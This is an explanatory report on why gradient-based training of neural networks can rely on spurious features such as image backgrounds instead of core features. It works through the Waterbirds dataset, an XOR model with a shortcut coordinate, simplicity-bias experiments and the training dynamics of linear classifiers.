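# Why gradient-based training can prefer a spurious feature to the core feature when source and target data differ

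## What does it mean for a network to use a spurious feature instead of the core feature?

Shortcut learning is a machine-learning model's tendency to base its predictions on a property of the input that accompanies the right answer in the training data but need not accompany it elsewhere. The models discussed here are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. A training procedure changes these weights step by step until the outputs match the labels (the right answers) on a set of examples. A network that has learned a shortcut can score very well on data that resemble its training set and badly on data that don't. This happens even when the training examples also contain a fully reliable cue.

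### Birds on the wrong background

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of composite bird images. To make it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs, sorted the species into waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds, and pasted each bird onto a background of water or forest. The label depends only on the bird, but in the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against forest.

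They then trained a ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, for 300 passes through the 4,795 training pictures, after which it classified all of them correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%.

Average accuracy is a poor way to tell a bird classifier from a background classifier, so the 60.0% is more informative than the 97.3%. The test set puts each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, but Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four combinations of bird and background by their share of the training set when they averaged. With this weighting, a network that used only the background would score 95%.

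The training data come from the source distribution (here, the 95/5 mixture), and people use the trained network on the target distribution (here, the balanced test set). The bird is the core feature, the property that determines the label in both distributions. The background is the spurious feature, or shortcut, which correlates with the label in the source but need not in the target. Pictures whose background matches the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. Papers often split these groups further by label, which gives the four combinations above. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst, usually a minority group.

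The minority share λ is the fraction of source examples in the minority group. A small λ means a strong spurious correlation. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water in the Waterbirds training set, so λ = 240/4,795, or 5%. The same fraction in the target, λ_T, is 0.5 in the Waterbirds test set but can be higher. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) describe a classifier trained on cows mostly in grass and camels mostly on sand, then tested only on cows in deserts and camels in meadows, so λ_T = 1. The source share λ can be zero. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also runs Waterbirds with the minority groups removed from training, and the labels then don't indicate whether to predict from the bird or the background.

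In this report, λ is the disagreeing fraction, but notation varies between papers. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses λ for the agreeing fraction, so its λ = 0.9 is λ = 0.1 here. The agreeing fraction is α in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) and ρ in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023); one minus either value gives λ. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) also uses ρ, but for the disagreeing fraction, so its ρ is the same as λ here.

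### What makes a feature spurious

Formally, the input has a core part $c$ and a spurious part $s$, and its label is $y$. Barsbey and colleagues define $c$ as the part whose distribution for a given label stays the same between source and target, and $s$ as the part whose distribution for a given label shifts. In Waterbirds, the probability that a waterbird has a water background drops from 0.95 in the source to 0.5 in the target, while the distribution of the waterbirds themselves stays the same.

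Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, use a condition on information instead. In the target,

$$P_T(y \mid c, s) = P_T(y \mid c),$$

which means that once the core feature is known, the spurious feature carries no further information about the label. They also require the reverse in the source: there, $s$ must carry information about $y$ that $c$ lacks.

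That second requirement is too strong for the cases that matter most here. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in the training set as well as in the target, so the background adds no information about the label in either. Puli and colleagues call such tasks perception tasks and base their whole argument on them, and Nagarajan and colleagues study them as "easy-to-learn" tasks. In a perception task, the best possible predictor on the source depends only on the core feature and is also the best possible predictor on the target.

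Tanaka and colleagues' requirement also fits a situation that can be explained without a theory of neural networks. If the bird were so blurred that its species stayed in doubt, the background would improve the guess, and any method that minimises error on the source ought to use it. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that many earlier theoretical examples had this form, with a core feature that only partly predicts the label, and that the explanation those examples offer no longer applies once the core feature fully predicts the label. Since the requirement doesn't exclude such cases, the condition on the target is the one to keep.

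*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) instead defines shortcuts as features that are easy to learn yet ultimately misleading. Under this definition, saying that networks learn shortcuts because they are easy to learn is close to a tautology. It seems better to define a shortcut by its unstable link with the label and treat its simplicity as a separate property that researchers can measure and vary.

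It remains to say what *using* a feature means. Qiu and colleagues measure it on data with equal-sized majority and minority groups. Their core correlation is the average of the label times the sign of the network's output, and their spurious correlation is the average of the spurious feature times that same sign (with both coded as +1 or −1). If the network's accuracy is $A_{maj}$ on the majority group and $A_{min}$ on the minority group, a line of algebra gives

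$$\text{core} = A_{maj} + A_{min} - 1, \qquad \text{spurious} = A_{maj} - A_{min}.$$

A network that gets everything right in the majority group and 60% right in the minority group therefore scores 0.6 for the core feature and 0.4 for the spurious one, so it uses a mixture of the two. A network that uses the spurious feature *instead of* the core feature is the extreme case, with scores of 0 and 1. These scores measure only the network's predictions, not whether the core feature is present in its hidden layer without affecting them.

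### The network and its training

Most of the theory concerns a much smaller network than a ResNet50, with a single hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x), \qquad \sigma(u) = \max(0,u).$$

Each of the $p$ neurons computes a weighted sum of the inputs with its own weights $w_j$, then applies the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The network multiplies each neuron's value by a second-layer weight $a_j$ and averages the results to get its output $f(x)$. This is called a two-layer network because it has a hidden layer and an output layer. Its prediction is the sign of $f(x)$.

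The margin of an example is $\gamma = y f(x)$, the label times the output. It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the output lies further from zero on the right side. The logistic loss turns the margin into a penalty:

$$\ell(\gamma) = \log(1 + e^{-\gamma}).$$

This is 0.69 at margin 0, 0.13 at margin 2 and 2.13 at margin −2. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so even a correctly classified example goes on contributing a little to the training signal. (Some of the papers multiply this loss by two, which for gradient descent amounts to doubling the step size.)

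Training starts from small random weights. A gradient step computes how the average loss would change with a slight change in each weight, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L,$$

where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Online SGD draws a fresh batch every time, so the number of samples used is the batch size times the number of steps: with batches of 5,000, five hundred steps use 2.5 million examples.

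The online setting is unrealistic for most applications, but it removes memorisation as a confounder. The ResNet50 was trained on the same few dozen pictures of waterbirds on land 300 times, and the gap between its perfect training accuracy and its 60.0% accuracy on new pictures is at least partly due to memorisation. In online SGD with inputs of many coordinates, examples rarely recur, so memorising them doesn't help. If the network still learns the shortcut, the cause must be something other than memorisation.

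### The XOR example

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, strip the Waterbirds situation down to something one can calculate with. An input is a list of $d$ coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is

$$y = -x_1 x_2,$$

which is +1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they match. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR for short. The pair $(x_1, x_2)$ plays the part of the bird. Neither coordinate is any use on its own: among inputs with $x_1 = +1$, half have label +1 and half have label −1, and the same goes for $x_2$.

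The third coordinate plays the part of the background. It equals $y$ in a fraction 1 − λ of the source and −$y$ in the rest. All the other coordinates are independent coin flips. Each of the four patterns of $(x_1, x_2)$ has probability 1/4, which $x_3$ then splits into a majority part of (1 − λ)/4 and a minority part of λ/4. With λ = 0.1:

| x1 | x2 | label y | x3 | group | probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
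| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | majority | 0.225 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | minority | 0.025 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | majority | 0.225 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | minority | 0.025 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | majority | 0.225 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | minority | 0.025 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | majority | 0.225 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | minority | 0.025 |

This is what Puli and colleagues call a perception task. In both the source and the target, $x_1$ and $x_2$ fully determine the label, so $x_3$ adds no further information. Only the relationship between $x_3$ and $y$ changes in the target, where the minority rows have total probability λ_T instead of 0.1.

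The first of the two competing predictors outputs $x_3$ regardless of the other inputs. It is right on all four majority rows, which make up 90% of the source, and wrong on every minority row. By Qiu and colleagues' measures, its core correlation is 0 and its spurious correlation is 1. A two-layer network can compute it with only two neurons, since $x_3 = \sigma(x_3) - \sigma(-x_3)$.

The second computes XOR exactly, and LaBonte and Muthukumar show that four neurons are enough:

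$$f^\star(x) = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(x_1 - x_2) + \sigma(x_2 - x_1) - \sigma(x_1 + x_2) - \sigma(-x_1 - x_2)\big].$$

Take $x_1 = +1$ and $x_2 = -1$. The first neuron gives 2 and the other three give 0, so the output is half of 2, or +1, which is the correct label. With $x_1 = x_2 = +1$, only the third neuron is active, and the output is −1. Each neuron is active for one of the four patterns of $x_1$ and $x_2$. None of them puts weight on $x_3$, so the network is right on all eight rows, whatever λ_T is. Its core correlation is 1 and its spurious correlation is 0.

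### Why capacity does not explain it

In the XOR example, the network uses the shortcut even though the shortcut fits the training distribution no better than the core feature does, and the network has room for other features.

Take the fit first. Multiply each predictor by a positive constant $k$, since training is free to scale the outputs up or down. The shortcut's average loss on the source is then

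$$0.9\,\log(1+e^{-k}) + 0.1\,\log(1+e^{k}),$$

which is lowest at $k = \log 9 \approx 2.2$, where it equals 0.325. It can't go lower, because a larger $k$ also makes the errors on the minority group more confident and so more expensive. The exact network's loss is just $\log(1+e^{-k})$. At $k = 1$ that is 0.313, already below the best the shortcut can do at any scale, and it falls towards zero as $k$ grows. A procedure that really found the minimum of the source loss would never end at the shortcut.

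The networks in the theory are large enough to compute XOR, which takes only four neurons. The training method can also learn it. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied the same data without the shortcut (λ = 1/2, which makes $x_3$ another coin flip) and proved that ordinary online SGD on the logistic loss brings a two-layer ReLU network to nearly zero loss. The number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than $d$, the number of coordinates.

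LaBonte and Muthukumar add the shortcut back and keep the same architecture, loss and algorithm. They prove that, after about as much training as the network needs to learn XOR alone, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority group and close to 0% on the minority group, so for practical purposes the network just outputs $x_3$.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows, faster than 1/log $d$. The shortcut's best attainable loss falls with λ, from 0.325 at λ = 0.1 to 0.056 at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0 the two predictors have the same loss on the source, which mostly removes the puzzle of why training would prefer the shortcut, at least in terms of loss. But they also ran a simulation at λ = 0.1 with $d = 100$ and ten neurons, and there too the weights on $x_3$ grew large while the XOR weights stayed small. With weaker correlations, their simulated networks did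 eventually learn XOR.

Puli and colleagues ask more generally why training on perception tasks prefers a model that exploits the shortcut when the core feature alone could drive the loss to zero. For XOR, the network can represent a better solution, and the same algorithm finds it when $x_3$ is noise. The remaining explanation is how a correlated $x_3$ changes the path gradient descent takes from its small random starting weights.

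## What makes one feature simpler than another, and how strong is the preference for it?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-based training to find predictors that use simple features, even when complex ones predict as well or better. How well it explains shortcuts depends on how "simple" is defined. If a feature counts as simple because networks end up using it, the explanation is circular. Researchers use at least four definitions, which don't always agree.

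### Four definitions

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary (the surface where the prediction changes) needs to classify as accurately as that feature alone allows. In the paper's example of telling white swans from bears, a nearly linear boundary on colour works for everything except polar bears, while shape gets almost every case right but needs a complicated boundary. In the XOR example, $x_3$ needs one piece. XOR needs two, such as the lines $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 = -1$, because the inputs with label +1 lie between them.

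For inputs made of +1s and −1s, another measure of simplicity is the degree of a Boolean function, which comes from the branch of mathematics that Qiu and colleagues used to build their synthetic data. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of coordinates, and its degree is the number of coordinates in the longest product. So $x_3$ has degree 1, $-x_1x_2$ has degree 2, and a parity, the product of $k$ coordinates, has degree $k$. The structure of the sum also matters. The staircase function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ and the parity $x_1x_2x_3$ both have degree 3, but a network can learn the staircase one coordinate at a time, starting from $x_1$, while the parity has no such intermediate steps.

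Degree and piece count can rank two features in opposite orders. The majority vote of three coordinates equals $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$, so it has degree 3, but a single linear piece separates its two classes. XOR has degree 2 and needs two pieces. Degree is the worse guide here, because any one coordinate in the majority vote predicts the answer 75% of the time, while a single coordinate in XOR predicts it no better than chance.

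A feature can also be simple because it is large or has little noise. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) adds a spurious pixel to images of handwritten digits, varies its brightness, and compares SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more even rates. SGD does better than Muon while the pixel is faint, because the digit is then the dominant feature. Once the pixel is bright, SGD concentrates on it and does worse. The piece count can't explain this reversal, because a single pixel needs one linear piece at any brightness.

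The fourth definition is description length. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression of the $N$ training labels. A predictor $p$ has a total cost in bits of

$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing the predictor and the sum is the cost of writing down the labels with its help. A feature is simple if the predictor that uses it has a small $L(p)$.

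The length of the shortest possible description would be a poor measure here, because the product of all 100 coordinates has a very short description ("multiply everything") but a degree of 100. Marty and colleagues instead measure $L(p)$ with a network. They shuffle every feature except one, train on growing amounts of data, and add up the extra loss on new examples until the network has learned the feature. In their coloured-digit images, $L(p)$ is low for colour and high for digit shape.

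This comes close to the circular definition above, since "simple" now means "quickly learned". But they measure each feature on its own, so it remains an open question which one a network will use when both are present. (The formula also predicts how much data it takes to change the choice.)

The table below compares the measures for the XOR example with $d = 100$ and λ = 0.1. The last row uses an elementary code that names only the relevant coordinates.

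| measure | shortcut x3 | XOR of x1 and x2 | simpler feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear pieces | 1 | 2 | x3 |
| degree | 1 | 2 | x3 |
| labels it gets wrong in the source | 10% | 0% | XOR |
| bits to name the coordinates | 6.6 | 12.3 | x3 |

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulation at these same values, the network preferred the other feature to XOR, even though XOR was less noisy. A definition of simplicity based on noise alone therefore can't be right.

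### Slabs, digits and cars

Shah and colleagues built data from one-dimensional blocks to measure how strong the preference is. In the linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. The noisy linear block is the same, except that a fraction $p$ of the examples fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of their label. In a $k$-slab block, positive and negative examples occupy $k$ alternating regions along the line, so a perfect classifier needs $k - 1$ linear pieces.

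They combined these blocks into 50-dimensional datasets and rotated the data at random. LMS-5 has one linear coordinate and 49 independent 5-slab coordinates. MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs. Each image in a third dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten 0 with a picture of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a picture of a truck. They didn't count linear pieces for MNIST-CIFAR, but assumed by analogy that the digit was the simple feature.

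Every slab and every linear coordinate in LMS-5 and MS-(5,7) predicts the label perfectly. To find out which ones a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues randomise a feature in the test data by replacing its values with values drawn independently of the label, leaving everything else unchanged. In this report's notation, this sets λ_T = 0.5 for that feature only. They then compute the AUC, which measures how well the network's outputs rank positive examples above negative ones. An AUC of 1.0 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance.

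On LMS-5 and MS-(5,7), randomising the simplest feature reduced the AUC of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to between 0.49 and 0.51, while randomising all 49 other features together left it at 1.00. On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard image networks had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.52 after randomising the digit and 1.00 after randomising the vehicle. Randomising the vehicle also hardly changed the size of their outputs, so the networks were just as confident when the vehicle contradicted the digit.

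The networks could learn the complex features. After Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, the same networks reached 100% accuracy on the slabs with the same number of examples, and one image network, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. The preference for the simple feature persisted even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. It also persisted across three optimisers, four activation functions, and initial weights scaled by factors from 0.1 to 10, and with dropout.

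Starting from a network that already used the slabs did change the result. A network trained on 7-slabs alone was trained further on data with a linear coordinate in place of one of the slabs. It still relied partly on the slabs but also learned to use the linear coordinate. When the second stage instead started from weights halfway between those of the slab-trained network and random ones, the final network used only the linear coordinate.

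These results concern predictions, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits MNIST-CIFAR and finds that the top-ranked components of trained networks do respond to the vehicle.

### A theorem for one linear and one slab coordinate

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a two-layer ReLU network. In their data, a linear coordinate $u$ equals the label. A 3-slab coordinate $s$ is 0 when the label is −1 and is randomly +1 or −1 when the label is +1. The other $d - 2$ coordinates are Gaussian noise.

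This is very close to the XOR example with λ = 0. There, $x_3$ equals the label, and $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, like $s$, is 0 when the label is −1 and ±1 when it is +1. The XOR example has a different type of noise and a second slab, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, with the labels reversed.

The theorem has several conditions. The network has $k$ neurons with output weights fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$, so that only the hidden weights train, from small Gaussian starting values with variance $1/(dk\log^4 d)$. The dimension $d$ must be larger than about $\sqrt{k}\log k$, and the number of samples must be at least of order $d^2$ and at most a fixed higher power of $d$. Training takes a constant number of steps with very large batches and uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\gamma)$, instead of the logistic loss. Then, with high probability, the test error is close to zero and each neuron's weights satisfy

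$$|w_u| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_s| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

The weight on the linear coordinate is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, and the weight on the slab has barely moved from its starting value.

Hidden weights of $2/\sqrt{k}$ give every example a margin of about 1, and the hinge loss is zero at a margin of 1. Fitting the linear coordinate therefore removes nearly all of the training signal before the network has learned anything from the slab. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the theorem does not establish what would happen with much longer training on that loss.

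A more general limitation is that both the theorem and the AUC results above have λ = 0, so the simple feature has no minority group. Using both features would give a larger margin and more robustness, but the training labels contain no evidence against the simple one.

### When the simple feature predicts less well

The noisy linear block removes that limitation. With $p = 0.1$, a tenth of the examples land in the gap around zero and half of those fall on the wrong side, so the linear coordinate alone allows at most 95% accuracy (λ = 0.05 in the notation used here). Shah and colleagues combined it with 49 7-slab coordinates, each of which allows 100%, and trained six fully connected networks. For each network, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and kept the best.

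The best networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on new data. Randomising the noisy coordinate reduced this to about 50%, so the networks were still relying on it. Networks of the same sizes trained without that coordinate reached about 100%. Adding a simple but noisy feature therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points even on the source distribution.

Memorisation complicates this result. The six networks had training accuracies of 98.4% to 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the examples that the linear coordinate gets wrong, and little loss remained to push them towards the slabs. But Shah and colleagues also report that stronger weight decay prevented this overfitting and still left both training and test accuracy at 95% after 10 million updates. Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation, although strong weight decay may itself have made the slabs harder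 to learn, since a boundary with many pieces tends to need larger weights.

One standard remedy, an ensemble that combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, didn't help. The test used a smaller training set and raised the noise to $p = 0.5$, so that the linear coordinate allowed only 75% accuracy. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75%, because every member used that coordinate and made the same mistakes. But on data with only 5-slabs, where single networks also scored about 75%, ensembles of 5 and 10 gained roughly 15 and 20 points because their members had learned to use different slabs.

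The other remedy was adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Shah and colleagues used ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps between the classes and ten 7-slabs with gaps three times as wide. The 5-slabs are simpler if judged by the number of pieces, but the 7-slabs are simpler if judged by the size of the gap. A classifier that used all twenty slabs could withstand alterations of up to about 0.62, and one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand up to 0.30. The adversarially trained networks used only the 5-slabs and withstood alterations of up to 0.25. When the alterations in training exceeded 0.30, which would have required the 7-slabs as well, training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%.

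In this contest, the piece count, not the size of the gap, predicted the network's choice. With the bright pixel in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, however, size changed the outcome while the piece count stayed fixed, so neither definition is sufficient. Both are probably partial stand-ins for how fast a network learns a feature, which Marty and colleagues measure directly.

### Why small initial weights give few features

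A wide network may not pick up many features at once, even though it has room for thousands of different neurons, because of what happens early in training. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, analyse this early phase for gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and the Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero.

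While all the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero on every example, and every example therefore has the same influence on the gradient. The loss is then approximately

$$L \approx \log 2 - \sum_k a_k\,G(w_k), \qquad G(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\phi(w^\top x_i),$$

where φ is the activation function and the network's output is the plain sum of its neurons. The sum over $k$ has no terms that involve two neurons, so each neuron changes as if the others weren't there, and all of them follow the same function $G$. Their growth is exponential, and it is fastest in the directions where $|G|$ is largest. If the weights start small enough, neurons in those directions dwarf all the others before the output becomes noticeable. Adding neurons doesn't add features, since $G$ depends on the data and not on the width.

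Lyu and colleagues analyse this for training data that a linear classifier can separate and that is symmetric, meaning that whenever $x$ is in the training set, so is $-x$ with the opposite label. $G$ is then linear and is largest along the average of $y_i x_i$. Every neuron turns towards that average or its opposite, and the network behaves like one with two neurons. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with probability $1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$ for $m$ neurons (99.8% for ten), the network converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin, so the bias towards linear functions persists to the end of training.

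However, the symmetry condition excludes datasets where a linear feature and XOR both predict the label perfectly, which is the conflict that matters for shortcuts. The condition requires the label to flip when every coordinate changes sign, but an XOR label stays the same. In Lyu and colleagues' one result without symmetry, adding three suitably placed points to any linearly separable dataset makes training converge to a linear boundary, even though a nonlinear one would have a larger margin.

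*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) drops the requirement of linear separability. It uses a smoothed ReLU and shows that, in the limit of small initial weights, each neuron either lines up with one of the directions where $|G|$ is largest or stays negligibly small. This holds until the weights reach a moderate size, when a network of any width approximates a small one with a single neuron per direction.

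For the XOR example, $G$ is simple enough to calculate by hand, treating the source distribution as the training set and using the ordinary ReLU. Take weight vectors of length 1 and λ = 0.1. A neuron on $x_3$ alone has

$$G = \frac{1 - 2\lambda}{4} = 0.200.$$

A neuron like those in the exact XOR network, with weights proportional to $x_1 - x_2$, has $G = 0.177$. The best mixture of these two directions reaches $\tfrac18\sqrt{2 + (1-4\lambda)^2} = 0.192$. The largest values of $|G|$ are therefore at $+x_3$ and $-x_3$, the two neurons that make up the shortcut network. Their values are only slightly larger, so the initial weights would have to be extremely small for the shortcut neurons to grow much larger than the rest in this phase. When λ is above 1/8, the mixture has the larger $|G|$.

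Tsoy and Konstantinov's own XOR case contains no shortcut. Their inputs cluster around four points, with one opposite pair labeled +1 and the other labeled −1. This is the running example's pattern rotated by 45 degrees. $|G|$ has four peaks, one at each cluster. With $m$ neurons, the network finds all four with probability at least about $1 - 4(3/4)^m$, which is 96% for 16 neurons.

To extend this to the end of training, they have to assume that a network with only four neurons, started near these directions, converges to four equally large neurons pointing exactly at the clusters. They don't prove this, but they do prove that the four-neuron network reaches perfect training accuracy under some conditions on the starting sizes, and that the assumed end point is a local maximum of the margin. Their simulations also converged towards it from starting sizes that differed by a factor of 1,000.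 In a separate simulation with 4,096 neurons, almost all the neurons ended up pointing in the four directions. The assumption looks reasonable for these symmetric data, but these results don't show that it would hold for data with a shortcut.

They also looked for the late-training effect in a ResNet-18 trained on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. At intervals during training, they fitted a lightly regularised classifier to the network's last-layer features to recognise the object, using data where the digit no longer matched it. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularisation, accuracy didn't fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times as large. This fits the idea that long training makes the simple features disproportionately large without erasing the others.

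### What the preference is good for

On Tsoy and Konstantinov's XOR data, the neurons settle on exactly the few directions that the task requires, so a network with thousands of neurons learns a correct function that four neurons could compute. Simplicity bias has a good reputation because of behaviour like this. Large networks can memorise random labels, so their capacity can't explain why they do well on new data from the source distribution. A preference for simple functions can explain it if the true rule is also simple.

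Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested how well this preference suits different tasks. They used an outer training loop to search for the activation function that generalised best on each dataset, and measured how much the networks' outputs varied along straight lines between training examples. On four standard image-classification datasets, the activation functions they found improved very little on the ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended near a smooth variant already in wide use. The learned activation functions did better than the ReLU on regression tasks and on 16 tabular datasets, and Teney and colleagues attribute the gains to more complex functions. The ReLU's bias therefore seems nearly ideal for image classification but harmful on some other tasks.

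Work on untrained networks suggests that the architecture alone can produce a simplicity bias. If so, gradient descent isn't the only source of the bias, and part of the preference for a shortcut may come from which functions a ReLU network represents most easily.

Simplicity bias can even protect against shortcuts when the shortcut is more complex than the core feature. Besides the colour, Marty and colleagues gave each of their digit images a watermark. Together with the other cues, it predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but only in the source. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns. The networks relied on the digit when they had moderate amounts of data. They switched to the watermark only with much more data, which made them worse on the target. Similarly, if $x_3$ were the core feature in the XOR example and the product of $x_1$ and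 $x_2$ were the spurious one, a preference for the simpler feature should favour the core feature.

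## Why does even a linear classifier pick up the shortcut?

Gradient descent can also prefer a spurious feature that is exactly as simple as the core feature. The smallest example of this has inputs of only two numbers,

$$x = (\beta_c\,y,\ \beta_s\,a),$$

where $y$ is the label, $a$ is +1 or −1 and agrees with $y$ in a fraction 1 − λ of the source, and $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are fixed positive sizes. The classifier has no hidden layer. It outputs $w_c\beta_c y + w_s\beta_s a$ and predicts the sign. Each feature needs one linear piece and has degree 1, so neither is simpler by those measures. The core feature is always right, and the only advantage the shortcut can have is its size.

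### The first steps of training

With the logistic loss, each example changes the weights in proportion to its label times its input times $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$, where γ is the example's margin. All weights start at zero, so every margin is initially 0 and this factor is 1/2 for every example. The average of $y \cdot y$ is 1 and the average of $y \cdot a$ is 1 − 2λ, which gives the first row of the table. The second row multiplies each rate by the size of the feature again, because a prediction depends on the weight times the input.

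| initial growth rate of | core | shortcut | with β_c = 1, β_s = 3, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the weight | β_c/2 | β_s(1 − 2λ)/2 | 0.5 and 1.2 |
| the contribution to the output | β_c²/2 | β_s²(1 − 2λ)/2 | 0.5 and 3.6 |

A feature's size affects the margin in two ways, because a larger input makes the weight grow faster and also makes each unit of weight contribute more. In the majority group, the contributions of the core and spurious features add up, so the margin starts to grow at a rate of 0.5 + 3.6 = 4.1. In the minority group, they oppose each other, so the margin initially changes at a rate of 0.5 − 3.6 = −3.1, and training starts by pushing minority examples toward the wrong label.

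Solving the equations numerically for very small steps shows how long this lasts. Time here is the number of steps times the learning rate. The minority margin falls to about −1.2 near time 1.8, then rises and becomes positive near time 10. On a target containing only minority examples (λ_T = 1), accuracy would be 0% until then and 100% afterwards.

Fazla and Hashemi give a condition for this early phase which, in terms of λ, reads

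$$\beta^s(1-2\lambda) > \beta^c.$$

They analyse extremely wide networks, which behave like linear functions of their weights. Their β's measure how strongly a training step on one example changes the output on another through each feature, not the sizes of the inputs. In the two-number example these strengths are $\beta_s^2$ and $\beta_c^2$, so their condition is the one for the *output*, $\beta_s^2(1-2\lambda) > \beta_c^2$, although it looks like the one for the shortcut's *weight* to grow faster.

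The two conditions can give different results. With $\beta_c = 1$, $\beta_s = 1.2$ and λ = 0.1, the core weight grows faster (1 against 0.96), but the shortcut's contribution outgrows the core's (1.15 against 1) and the classifier still gets worse on the minority. The output condition is the right one for Fazla and Hashemi's theorem because the theorem concerns the loss. They prove that the expected minority loss first rises above log 2, its value at margin 0.

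They also recorded the outputs of a ResNet50 during training on Waterbirds, for pictures of landbirds on land and for the bird and the background shown separately. The output for the background alone settled much faster than the output for the bird alone. The calculation predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because a background is simpler than a bird.

### Where long training leads

When a linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps increasing the length of the weight vector, but its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution. This solution is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

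For the two-number example with any minority examples at all, the requirements are

$$\beta_c w_c + \beta_s w_s \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \beta_c w_c - \beta_s w_s \ge 1.$$

Any weight on the shortcut, positive or negative, reduces the margin of one group, and the core weight has to grow to make up for it. The shortest solution therefore uses only the core feature, with $w_c = 1/\beta_c$ and $w_s = 0$, however large $\beta_s$ is and however small λ is, provided λ isn't zero.

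Training approaches this limit extremely slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues solve the case $\beta_c = \beta_s = 1$ exactly for the exponential loss $e^{-\gamma}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss once margins are large. At time $t$,

$$w_c + w_s = \ln(1 + 2(1-\lambda)t), \qquad w_c - w_s = \ln(1 + 2\lambda t).$$

At λ = 0.1, the ratio $w_s/w_c$ is 0.46 at time 10, 0.17 at time 1,000 and 0.08 at time one million, and it would not reach 0.01 until about time $10^{48}$. The classifier never unlearns the shortcut in this case. The shortcut's weight $w_s$ rises and levels off at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, or 1.10. The ratio falls only because the core weight $w_c$ keeps growing logarithmically.

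Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew. Early in training, when all examples count equally, the gradients add weight to the shortcut in proportion to 1 − 2λ. Later gradients could correct this, but they shrink as the loss falls. For linear classifiers on their "easy-to-learn" tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's relative contribution declines like $1/\ln t$, times a factor that increases with the strength of the correlation.

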